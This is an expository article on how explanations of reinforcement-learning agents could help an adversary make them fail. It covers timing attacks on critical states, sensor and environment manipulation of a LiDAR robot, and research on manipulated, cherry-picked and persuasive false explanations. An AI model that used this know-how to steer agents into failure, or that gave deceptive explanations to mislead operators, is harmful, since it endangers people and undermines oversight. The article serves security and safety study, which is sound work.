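# Malicious use of explanations: how an agent's counterfactual explanations could help an adversary make it fail

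## What do an agent's factual and counterfactual explanations tell the person who reads them?

Malicious use of explanations means using an AI agent's account of its own behaviour to make that agent fail. An adversary learns the same things from an explanation as a well-meaning reader does. An agent here is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as software that steers a car, moves a robot or proposes the next dose of a drug. Many agents learn by trial and error, and what they learn is stored in the weights of a neural network, where neither users nor developers can simply read it. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field and notes that methods for producing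 counterfactual explanations are under-represented. These explanations describe what would have been different if the agent had acted differently or met other circumstances.

### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is trained by reward. At each step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, called the reward. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

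Suppose a robot carries coffee across an office building. At a junction it can take the long corridor or cut through the lobby, where a cleaner has just mopped the floor. A delivery earns 10 points. The corridor costs 4 points in time and the lobby only 1, but on the wet floor there is a 30% chance of a spill, which ends the trip at minus 20. Leaving the discount aside, Q for the corridor is 10 − 4 = 6. For the lobby it is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3. The robot takes the corridor. On a dry floor the lobby would have been worth 9, and the robot would have gone that way. (A real agent has only estimates of these numbers, and some agents learn a policy without storing a Q value for every action.)

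A factual explanation tells the reader why the agent took the action it took. For the robot, it might be "The lobby floor is wet." Saliency maps, a common technique for agents that work from images, highlight the parts of the image that influenced the decision. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) also describes reward decomposition, which splits Q into named components. For the robot, it would show that the lobby saves 3.3 points of time but loses 3 in missed deliveries and 6 in spills. This explanation is partly counterfactual, because it compares the chosen action with one the robot did not take.

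### Another action, or another situation

Counterfactual explanations were first used in machine learning for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In the standard example, an applicant who is refused a loan learns that the model would have approved it if their income had been higher and everything else had stayed the same. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition used for classifiers does not carry over directly to agents, whose decisions form a sequence and depend on goals and plans as well as the present input. A counterfactual about an agent can change at least two things, the action and the situation.

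A counterfactual outcome explanation describes what would have followed from another action or sequence of actions, as in "Had the robot crossed the lobby, it would probably have spilled the coffee." A counterfactual state explanation describes how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to choose another action, as in "Had the floor looked dry, the robot would have crossed the lobby." The second example uses the word "looked" because a policy responds to sensor readings. The outcome explanation is mostly a claim about the world, that wet floors are slippery, while the state explanation is a claim about the policy that nobody could work out from knowledge of floors alone.

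Outcome explanations are the easier kind to produce if a simulator is available. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and colleagues (2018) that runs the agent's own policy and an alternative policy from the same state for a set number of steps, then reports what happens on one path but not the other. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Amitai and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of such alternative outcomes in a highway-driving environment.

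State explanations take more work, because someone has to find a situation that differs little from the real one and still changes the agent's choice. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for agents that play Atari video games. Their agent compresses each game image into 256 numbers, from which its last layer computes a probability for every action. A separate network maps those numbers into a smoother space, where small moves still correspond to plausible game situations. From the point z₀ that stands for the actual image, the method searches for a point z that minimises

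‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)),

where π(z, a′) is the probability that the agent takes the alternative action a′ at z. The squared distance keeps the new point near the old one, and the logarithm pushes towards the other action. An image generator then paints the corresponding game image. In one example from Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at descending aliens, the method removes a single enemy and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

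The researchers then tested whether people learn anything from such pictures. They trained a normal Space Invaders agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship, with nearly equal scores, and asked 30 people who were not machine-learning experts which of the two was malfunctioning. After watching videos, 17 of the 30 (57%) picked the flawed agent. After studying the altered images, 27 did (90%), and 60% could also name the flaw, which none of them could do before. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's altered images, because its position made no difference to what that agent did. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which generates altered images in a different way, produced the same pattern on a flawed agent of this kind.

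### From the action one wanted to the situation it required

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the fact that users who aren't programmers can't retrain a robot but can change its surroundings, for example by moving a chair. Some agents learn both a policy and a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Given an action the agent did not take, the world model predicts what would have happened, and this prediction serves as an outcome explanation. But the user who wanted that action usually knows the outcome already, and wants to know what stopped the agent. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a reverse world model, on the same experience in reverse time order. It takes the desired next state and the desired action and generates the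 state that should have come before. The user sees this state as a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to act as the user wanted.

The researchers tested the explanations on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in a small game world, where the recipes were deliberately odd (lava was one ingredient) so that common sense would not help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something the agent had always found in the same place during training. All participants also saw four snapshots from each video. For the 37 people in the explanation group, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see. Participants had to name the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being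 right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload, and took no longer over the task (3.55 minutes per scenario against 3.68, not a significant difference). The pooled figures count each person's four answers separately, so they overstate the amount of independent evidence, but the gap is large and appears in every scenario when each is analysed separately.

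It is less clear how far the result generalizes. The control group received no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a reverse world model beats a simpler aid. Showing a picture of the expected scene next to the real one also made the task partly one of spotting the difference. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted their agents so that they would fail when a familiar object was missing. Most importantly, they suggest that users could then steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this. Their participants diagnosed failures and did not try to make an agent take a particular action.

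### Better and worse alternatives

Counterfactuals also differ in whether their outcome is worse than what happened (downward) or better (upward). The counterfactual about the spilled coffee is downward. If the robot had instead crossed the lobby and spilled the coffee, an upward counterfactual would be "had it taken the corridor, the coffee would have arrived."

Downward counterfactuals justify an agent's decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot that turns left and explains the turn by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. For a well-trained agent, most answers to "why not the other action?" will be of this kind, since the agent chose the action it expected to turn out best. Upward counterfactuals help repair mistakes, and much of the technical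 work on action sequences focuses on them.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) is the clearest case. The method starts from a failure, such as a car crash in a driving simulator, goes back a fixed number of steps (five in the driving task), and looks for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure. An evolutionary search generates many variants of the original sequence, discards any that still crash, and recombines and mutates the rest. It favours variants that change few actions, change them only a little, and work even if the other traffic behaves differently. The method found a successful sequence for 89% of 247 crashes, and for all 62 failures in a second task, growing a tomato plant. In the driving task, the new sequences also avoided a crash in about 85% of the simulated variations in traffic. For the tomato plant the same measure is 0.0, which at face value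 means that the new sequences worked only in the weather of the original episode.

In the user study, full counterfactual explanations did not make people better at diagnosing or correcting new crashes. Sixty people saw ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both then looked at new crashes without explanations. The first group identified the responsible action in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%, and they found a working correction in 17.03% and 18.5%, respectively. Yet the people who had seen the full counterfactuals rated them as more useful and were more confident that they understood the agent.

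This doesn't necessarily contradict the coffee study, where each reader had the explanation of the failure in question on the screen. Here, readers had to apply what they had learned from old crashes to new ones. A counterfactual probably informs people well about its own case but rather poorly about the policy as a whole. The matter isn't settled, though, because *RACCER* (2023), an earlier method from the same two researchers, helped people predict an agent's behaviour better than a rival method's explanations did.

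### Whether the explanation is true of the agent

All of this assumes that the explanation has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches what actually drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose that every wet floor in the coffee robot's training had a yellow warning sign, and the policy learned to avoid the sign. The explanation "Had the floor looked dry, the robot would have crossed the lobby" would then be plausible but false. The robot would cross a wet floor without a sign and refuse to cross a dry floor with one, so a reader who relied on the explanation would predict wrongly in both cases.

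Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited by Olson and colleagues, found that some saliency techniques gave the same results even after the model's parameters or training labels were randomly shuffled, so those results can't reveal much about the model. The reverse world model has a different weakness. It is trained to reconstruct earlier scenes from the agent's experience, not to find scenes in which the policy actually picks the action in question. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions are only as good as its training, and are most uncertain for situations the agent rarely met.

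A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful. Olson and colleagues showed a second group of 30 people real game images instead of generated ones. Each image showed the nearest recorded moment at which the agent had acted differently. These images were authentic by definition, but they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and the share of people who picked the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%. A drop of that size could be chance in so small a group, but the real images clearly did not help as the generated ones had.

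The obvious way to check a state explanation is to run the policy on the altered state and see whether it takes the other action. Olson and colleagues warn that passing this check proves little, since a network may also give the other action a high probability on images that clearly did not come from the game. Unrealistic states are also a problem outside games. Gajcin and colleagues applied four methods to a simulated bike-sharing network. The method that generates states from a dataset respected basic constraints, such as a station holding no more bikes than its capacity, in only 82% of cases. The three methods that search through states the simulator can reach respected them in 100% of cases, but took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while the generative method took less than a millisecond.

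## How could an adversary use these explanations to cause failure?

To harm an agent, an adversary must do more than predict its behavior. The adversary has to collect explanations relevant to the right decisions, find an alternative action that would end badly, learn which circumstances would lead the agent to take that action, and be able to bring those circumstances about.

### What the adversary sees, wants and can influence

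The adversary here is an outsider who can read the agent's explanations and watch its behaviour as any bystander could, but who cannot see its network's weights and has not tampered with its training. Some adversaries can only read explanations that other people asked for. Others can ask their own questions, which is more useful because they can choose which alternatives to learn about. With agents that operate a computer for a user, what the adversary exploits may not look like an explanation. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) classes the agent's visible reasoning as an attack surface.

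The simplest way for an adversary to measure the agent's failure is by the return the agent loses, but this measure covers only what the reward covers. The coffee robot loses points for delays and spills, but not when a cleaner slips on the spilled coffee. The agent's values are therefore a poor guide for an adversary who cares about harms outside the reward.

The adversary also needs some way to affect the agent, whether through its sensor readings, its surroundings, the commands it receives or the person who operates it. Most of these ways probably allow only limited influence. An operator will soon notice someone who interferes at every step, so a realistic adversary has a few attempts and must choose when to use them.

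### Finding an alternative that ends badly

An explanation system exists to answer questions, so collecting explanations may take no more than ordinary use of it. In a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022), which Saulières describes, the user proposes the alternative. The method applies the user's action, lets the agent's own policy take over from there, and compares the rewards along the two paths. This is very close to the definition of an action value, so a user who asks about an alternative b gets an estimate of how much worse it is than the agent's own choice a. That difference is the value gap:

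Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The coffee robot's value gap is 6 − 0.3 = 5.7 points. The gap already allows for recovery, because Q(s, b) assumes that the agent returns to its own policy after one bad action. If the robot could turn round at the lobby door and go back to the corridor, a wrong turn would only delay it slightly. A state is critical if some available alternative has a large value gap. If the agent's estimates of these values are wrong, an adversary who relies on them will be wrong too.

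Some explanations include the agent's Q values. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several kinds of explanation for an agent that crosses a small grid with dangerous obstacles. In one example, the agent goes up rather than down. One version of the explanation gives the average Q value along each path, 9.85 for up and 9.69 for down. The difference of 0.16 is only roughly a value gap, since it averages over whole paths. Another version says that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles. That would suggest a serious hazard to an adversary, but going by the Q values, the expected loss is below 2% of the return. A verbal explanation can identify the kind of harm, but an adversary needs numbers, or a large collection of answers, to rank one decision against another.

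The same work also includes a heat map of the highest Q value at each position, but this is less useful to an adversary than it looks. A low value may just mean that the agent will do badly from that position whatever it does, in which case the adversary would gain little by interfering.

Explanations that justify a decision by the danger it avoided are more convenient for an adversary. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) deals with agents that follow explicit rules (the "policies" of the title, as opposed to learned policies) and incur penalties for breaking them. The framework uses these penalties to detect undesirable events in scenarios where the agent acts differently. It then explains that the agent acted as it did because, "had it not, undesirable event X would have occurred". This is sensible to tell an honest user, but an adversary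 who collects enough of these explanations has a list of harmful alternatives, with the harmless ones already filtered out.

Upward counterfactuals can also help an adversary cause failure. An explanation of how a car could have avoided a crash comes with the sequence of actions that led to the crash.

### Twenty decisions, two of them critical

Knowing the value gaps matters most to an adversary who can interfere only a few times. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions during a task. The worst alternative has a gap of 50 at 2 of them and a gap of 1 at the other 18. The adversary can force the worst alternative twice. If they pick the two decisions at random, the agent loses an average of (2 × 50 + 18 × 1) / 20 = 5.9 per forced decision, so the expected loss is 11.8. An adversary who knows which decisions are critical causes a loss of 100, more than eight times as much. Random picks usually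 cause a loss well below 11.8, because in 153 of the 190 possible pairs, or about 81%, both decisions are minor and the agent loses 2.

| Decisions the adversary can force | Average loss, random timing | Loss, informed timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 50 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 59 | 108 |
| 20 | 118 | 118 |

An adversary who can interfere everywhere doesn't need to know where to interfere. Knowing when to interfere also wouldn't help if all 20 gaps were equal. It helps most against an agent that is safe nearly all the time but occasionally in a situation where one mistake would be disastrous.

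The example assumes that the gaps do not depend on earlier interference. A single intervention does not need this assumption, because it lowers the agent's expected return by exactly the gap at that state (ignoring the discount). A second intervention, at a later state s′ where the agent would choose a′ and the adversary forces b′, lowers the return by a further Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, b′). But the agent might never have reached s′ without the first intervention. If the first intervention spills the coffee, the trip is over and a second can do no more damage, so the total loss stays at 50. If it instead leaves the robot at the top of a staircase, the next gap could be much larger than 50.

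The adversary also has to recognise a critical state when it recurs, which is difficult because most of what they know comes from explanations of earlier decisions. Participants in the crash study by Gajcin and Dusparic struggled to apply old explanations to new crashes. An adversary would presumably have the same trouble with an agent that keeps meeting new situations, and less with a robot that drives the same route every day.

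*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that explanations can identify the moments when an agent's correct actions matter most, so that an adversary needs only a few interventions. It urges researchers to consider this before making explanation systems easily accessible. Developers use the same information to find weaknesses. For example, the method *xSRL* (2024) locates safety-critical states, which it defines by estimated risk rather than by the value gap, and forces bad actions there as a test. Researchers have also measured attacks that use explanations this way on simulated agents.

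### Getting the agent to choose it

An adversary who can override the agent's commands only needs to know a bad alternative action, b, and when to force it. An adversary who instead manipulates the agent's sensors or surroundings needs to know which inputs would make the policy itself choose b. State explanations help with this, but outcome explanations don't.

Researchers design counterfactual explanations to show what would make an agent act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* requires explanations to convey both which objects would have to change and how. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot that doesn't behave as its user expects because of the colour of a pallet, which the user hadn't thought important. Once the explanation shows what the robot needed to see, the user can change the scene to get the desired behaviour. An adversary could use the same kind of explanation to make the robot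 fail. But nobody in their coffee study tried to steer the agent, so it is still only a hypothesis that users, honest or hostile, could control an agent by changing its surroundings.

Changing the situation does no harm by itself. If somebody dries the lobby floor, the coffee robot crosses the lobby and earns 9 points instead of 6. The agent chooses b in the altered situation because, as far as it can tell, b is a good choice there. The adversary gains only if the agent perceives the altered situation while the danger of the original one persists. If the wet floor looks dry to the robot, for example, its expected return falls from 6 to 0.3. In symbols, the policy must choose b on some input o′ while the true state s still has a large gap Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). A state explanation carries information about o′, and an outcome explanation carries information about the gap.

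This makes some state explanations much more sensitive than others. Suppose again that the robot has learned to avoid the yellow warning sign rather than the water. A faithful explanation would reveal that the robot's choice depends on the sign, which doesn't affect whether it slips and can be removed while the floor stays wet. Olson and colleagues' altered images revealed a comparable blind spot in the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Developers particularly want explanations to expose these dependencies so they can fix them, but until they do, the information is just as useful to an adversary.

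It is less certain how much explanations improve predictions of what an agent will do next. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a language model queries a driving simulator about a car's behaviour, including what would have happened if another vehicle had gone straight or been absent, and writes an explanation from the results. The researchers gave the best-rated explanations to a second language model and had it pick the car's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. Without an explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the manoeuvres right. With one, it got 50% to 73% of the goals and 45% to 73% of the manoeuvres right, depending on which of five language models had written the explanation. The standard errors on the last two ranges are about 10 percentage points, so the evidence for a gain is weak, and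 the test had no human participants.

### When explanations add nothing

An adversary who causes harm with explanations in hand might have caused it without them. The comparison that matters is with a baseline attacker, who has the same channel of influence but no explanations. If L is the expected loss that an attacker can cause, the harm added by explanations is

L(channel and explanations) − L(channel alone).

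In the example of the 20 decisions this is 100 − 11.8 = 88.2, but only because the baseline attacker there knows nothing. An attacker who could guess one critical decision from common sense would already cause an average loss of 53.6 (50 for that decision and 3.6 for a random pick among the other 19), so explanations could add only 46.4. For example, anyone can guess that a wet floor is a bad place for the coffee robot. The baseline attacker is less likely to know what makes the robot think a floor is wet.

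Both terms are zero if the adversary has no channel of influence. Someone who knows exactly which sensor reading would send a robot into a wall cannot cause the crash without access to the robot's sensors or surroundings, though they might pass the knowledge on or gain access later.

The two terms are also equal if the baseline attacker can already simulate the agent. This requires a copy of the policy, or unrestricted use of it, and a model of the environment good enough to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. An attacker with both can estimate the value gaps and search for inputs that trigger a given action, so explanations would at most save time. The language models that query the driving simulator are in much the same position, because they have the simulator's results before they write any explanation. Publishing both an agent's weights and its simulator exposes it to such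 attackers from the start.

Partial access is probably more common. An attacker who has only the agent's policy can find inputs that change the agent's choice but cannot work out what the new choice would lead to. Outcome explanations would supply that information. If the attacker has only a simulator of the agent's surroundings, they can find harmful actions but not what prompts the agent to take them, which state explanations would help reveal.

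Even an attacker who has neither can sometimes infer what an agent would do. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) considers how to answer counterfactual questions when simulation is impossible or limited. In its example, some agents love red pills and others love green ones. An analyst who knows this population sees one agent pick up a red pill when the left of two doors is open. The analyst can conclude with 99.6% probability that this agent loves red pills, and then estimate what it would have done if the right door had been open. This inference depends entirely on prior knowledge of similar agents, so without a suitable reference population the analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims.

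Explanations therefore probably help an adversary most when the agent is unusual, its weights are secret and its environment is hard to simulate. They should help least when the agent is mass-produced and many people have watched it for years. A false explanation can even reduce the harm if the adversary believes it. In the example, a false explanation that directs the adversary to two minor decisions leads to a loss of 2, which is less than the average loss from random timing.

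### Explanations that mislead their readers

An adversary who wants to make an agent fail needs true explanations. Other work on the abuse of explanations concerns false or selective ones, which harm the people who receive them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list the two problems separately. The threat to agents comes from what they call "revealing" explanations, which expose personal, sensitive or proprietary information. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns the bank's secret threshold when she is told that an income above $3,000 would have been enough. A "cherry-picked" explanation leaves out inconvenient information, for example that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man.

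Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, studied the case in which the owner of a model deceives an auditor. Many methods look for a counterfactual x′ by starting from the applicant's real data x and moving step by step to reduce

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's probability of approval, d is a distance and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Such a search can stop at different points depending on where it starts. Slack and colleagues therefore trained models together with a small perturbation of the data. From the real data, the search finds changes of similar size for men and women, and the auditor concludes that the model treats them alike. From the perturbed data, which in one example differ by half a year in a man's age, the same search finds a much shorter route to approval. On data about loans and violent crime,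 the favoured group's changes became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

A dishonest provider can mislead people by choosing which explanation to show, without tampering with the model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first by the criterion that the provider really uses. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a loan, and the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters only her income and her gender. To hide the role of gender, the provider can look through the other valid counterfactuals and then announce a different but respectable criterion, the smallest overall distance. An explanation that leaves her gender unchanged ranks first by that criterion. Even with full access to the procedure, auditors often couldn't tell cherry-picked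 explanations from honest ones, because legitimate counterfactuals already differed from each other by more than the cherry-picking changed them.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that safeguards should rely on reproducible and standardised procedures. This is good advice for guarding against a dishonest provider, but it could also help an adversary who wants the agent to fail, because consistent explanations are easier to collect and trust.

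The third kind of abuse aims to make users trust wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) consider an attacker who controls how a language model explains an answer but cannot change the answer. They measure success by comparing trust in ordinary explanations with trust in adversarial explanations of wrong answers, and their more than 200 participants trusted the two nearly equally. The most effective adversarial explanations sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the field, while mismatched styles sharply reduced trust. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-driven fields such as medicine. Counterfactual reasoning was one of the styles they varied, but it served only to persuade and did not have to be true of the model.

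An adversary could combine this with the threat to agents by influencing the agent's human operator. True explanations would show the adversary which decision to target, and a persuasive false one might get the operator to approve the harmful alternative. Fan and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

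## What would the threat look like in a robot or a treatment system?

Few robots can explain themselves counterfactually yet. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine typical approaches to robot explanation and places only three at the level where a robot can answer "What if I had acted differently?" Some newer systems go further, and their outputs suggest what an adversary could learn. Their developers meant them for honest users, and none compared attackers who have the explanations with attackers who don't. One team tried to crash its own robot with the help of a counterfactual explanation but did not succeed.

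### Inputs that change what a robot does

The robot in that attempt was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot for research and teaching. Its LiDAR, a laser sensor, measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 180 directions. A learned policy turns these distances and the direction and distance of the goal into a command that sets the robot's forward and turning speeds. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) presents a method for answering questions such as "What would have made the robot reverse?" The user specifies a range for the command. A genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one in *ACTER*, then looks for an arrangement of circles and rectangles around the robot that would produce a command in that range. For each arrangement, the method computes the distances the LiDAR would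 measure and runs the policy on them.

The shapes matter to an adversary because people can build them. DiCE, a general-purpose method that Remman and Lekkas tried for comparison, changed the readings without regard to their neighbours and produced noise that no real room would return. Only someone who controlled the sensor's signal could use such a result. In one mode of the new method, the reading in direction i is

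dᵢ = min(bᵢ, cᵢ),

where bᵢ is the real distance and cᵢ is the distance to an imagined object. This is what the LiDAR would measure if somebody put the objects in the room and changed nothing else.

Remman and Lekkas asked what would make a robot reverse in an empty room with the goal straight ahead. The four counterfactuals they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box there, the robot began by reversing. Singh and colleagues had only suggested that people could steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, and here it worked, at least in one trial. But this counterfactual wouldn't help an adversary, since anyone could guess that a robot backs away from a box.

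In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make the robot crash. They put a large box in front of it, which made the policy choose to reverse, and asked what would make it drive forward instead. One answer was to add more obstacles in front, a counterintuitive change that a baseline attacker is unlikely to have thought of. When they added a second, smaller box, the robot drove forward at first, then manoeuvred back and forth a little, turned right and went around both boxes.

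The explanation had correctly predicted one command. But the robot issues a new command after every new set of readings, so it could recover from one wrong command, and the value gap was small. Remman and Lekkas conclude that an agent's action in one step may not predict what it does next. To cause a crash, an adversary would need either a situation that keeps misleading the policy until the robot hits the obstacle or a state in which a single wrong command is enough, such as the edge of a staircase. Still, this was one trial of one explanation, so it is weak evidence that such attempts usually fail.

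A collection of explanations can reveal more than any single one. The researchers had noticed that their robot liked to turn left, so they simulated a box 2.5 metres ahead and generated 100 answers to the question of what would make it turn right. All 100 had obstacles only on the left. Anyone who reads them learns a habit of the policy, that it turns left around an obstacle unless something is in the way, and a habit is more likely to carry over to new places than the answer to one question. (Whoever runs the search can experiment on the policy anyway, so the answers matter mainly to an outsider who sees them.)

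Instead of a learned policy, many robots follow a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions to check and actions to carry out. The robot runs through the plan repeatedly in a fixed order. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) turns such a tree into a causal model, a network that records which variables influence which. The designers add what they know about the surroundings, for example that slower users take longer to answer. If somebody asks why the robot did A rather than B, the method changes one variable at a time in the model and checks whether the robot would then have done B. It tries pairs of changes only if no single change is enough.

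Their example is a robot that leads a memory exercise. It shows a sequence of symbols, the user gets the sequence wrong, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration was 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much such an answer can contain: the variable that decided the matter, its current value and a value at which the robot would have decided otherwise. (The program tries only certain values of a continuous variable, so the real threshold could lie somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8.)

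To test whether the explanations are faithful, Love and colleagues changed one variable at the start of a run and asked the program to explain the first resulting difference in behaviour. They made 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees. The behaviour differed in 687 of them, and the explanations included the changed variable every time. They also made 200 comparisons for the memory exercise, using a tree of 33 nodes and simulated users. The behaviour differed in 196 of these, and the explanations again always included the changed variable. No answer took longer than 1.3 seconds.

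The changed variable was often one of many, though. For the memory exercise, the program gave 9.7 explanations on average and up to 37. An honest user has to work out which of them matters, but an adversary needs only one change that they can bring about, because each explanation describes a change that would have been enough, according to the model. The system is also designed for follow-up questions about the cause of a cause, so an adversary who can't influence a variable directly could ask what influences it, and keep asking until the answer is something they can influence.

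Old explanations are easier to reuse here than in the crash study by Gajcin and Dusparic, because the method assumes a deterministic tree, where the same state always leads to the same decision, and because the explanation gives the rule itself. This adds to the danger only if the tree is secret and the rule isn't obvious, and anyone could guess without an explanation that a frustrated user will cut an exercise short. The harm in this case is also small. A similar explanation of when a robot stops supporting a patient who is learning to walk would be more serious.

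### Records of past failures

An adversary who knows how to change an agent's decisions still has to know which ones are worth changing. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explains a driving agent's choices by the training experiences that taught it to avoid the alternatives. In the CARLA driving simulator, the agent drives a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Five times a second, it picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It keeps its Q values in a table, and a log records every update to the table during training. *D'BEAST* calls an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or driving too close to something.

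Because the updates are simple arithmetic, the researchers could replay the log exactly and leave some updates out. With the complete log, the agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It never reached the goal when they left out the bad experiences from the final 1,200 training episodes, or when they kept those experiences but removed the penalties.

They then looked at 47 decisions that the altered agents made shortly before failing, in states where the intact agent would have acted differently. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they could remove, or strip of its penalties, to change the intact agent's choice. In 46 of the 47 cases, they found a group that, when changed this way, made the intact agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience.

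In one of these cases, the agent brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The explanation is that going straight in this state took it off the road in training episode 435. The explanation also includes the Q values, which show a value gap of 6.14 points in favour of braking and steering left. An adversary who can override the agent's commands would learn in which state to do so, which action to force and what happened when the agent took that action in training.

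An adversary who works through the car's sensors or surroundings would learn less, because the explanation identifies an entry in the training log, not the readings that would make the finished agent accelerate. To exploit that entry directly, someone would have to alter the log and have the agent retrained on it, which an outsider cannot do. Even then, the effect is uncertain. Irfan and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of editing a fixed log, whereas an agent trained afresh would explore differently. It might leave the road again and relearn the lesson.

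The explained decisions were also often not the ones that mattered most. In nine valid test runs, a failing agent drove up to the explained decision and the intact agent then took over. The intact agent reached the goal in only three. In the other six, the car was one to four steps (less than a second) from leaving the road and the intact agent could no longer save it, so the decisive mistake must have come earlier. An adversary who studied only the last decision before each failure would often target a moment when the agent could no longer avoid failing. Many of the agent's choices on the full route were also near ties, with a median difference of 0.009 between the two highest Q values. In such a state, an adversary gains almost nothing by switching the agent to its second choice, although some other action may still be disastrous.

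All of this comes from one simulated agent, trained once, whose input is seven coarse features of the road. For an agent with a neural network, these explanations could only be estimated, and the estimates would need to be checked for fidelity.

### Doses that would have worked better

In healthcare, the closest example is the agent in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, which sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator. Every three minutes, the agent receives the patient's blood glucose level, its rate of change and the carbohydrates eaten, and sets a dose. It earns the highest reward while glucose stays between 90 and 140 mg/dL, and the penalties grow as glucose moves further outside that range.

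The researchers start from one hour of treatment, τ, with doses a₀, a₁, … and return G(τ). They look for another course τ′ from the same starting point, with doses a₀′, a₁′, …, that has the smallest distance

D = Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

and still satisfies

G(τ′) > G(τ).

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Apart from δ, each term is the relative change in one dose, so a 10% change in a single dose adds 0.1 to D. In the worked example, the observed hour has a return of 12.8, and the best alternative has 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. Over 20 doses, that distance is an average change of just under 6% per dose.

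The researchers train a second policy to generate the alternatives instead of searching for each one separately. It is trained to maximise G(τ′) − λD, where λ sets the penalty for departing from the original doses. They ran both this policy and the original ten times from the start of each recorded hour and counted, for each policy, the hours for which at least one run did better than the record. Another version had to follow a fixed dosing rule whenever glucose was below 100 mg/dL. They repeated the experiment on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the fixed rule was to leave the engines off at low sideways speeds.

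| Recorded segments with a better alternative | One patient or gravity setting | Several |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, trained counterfactual policy | 53% | 44% |
| Insulin, same with a fixed rule in some states | 53% | 48% |
| Insulin, original policy run again | 44% | 39% |
| Landing, trained counterfactual policy | 81% | 82% |
| Landing, same with a fixed rule in some states | 31% | 42% |
| Landing, original policy run again | 61% | 50% |

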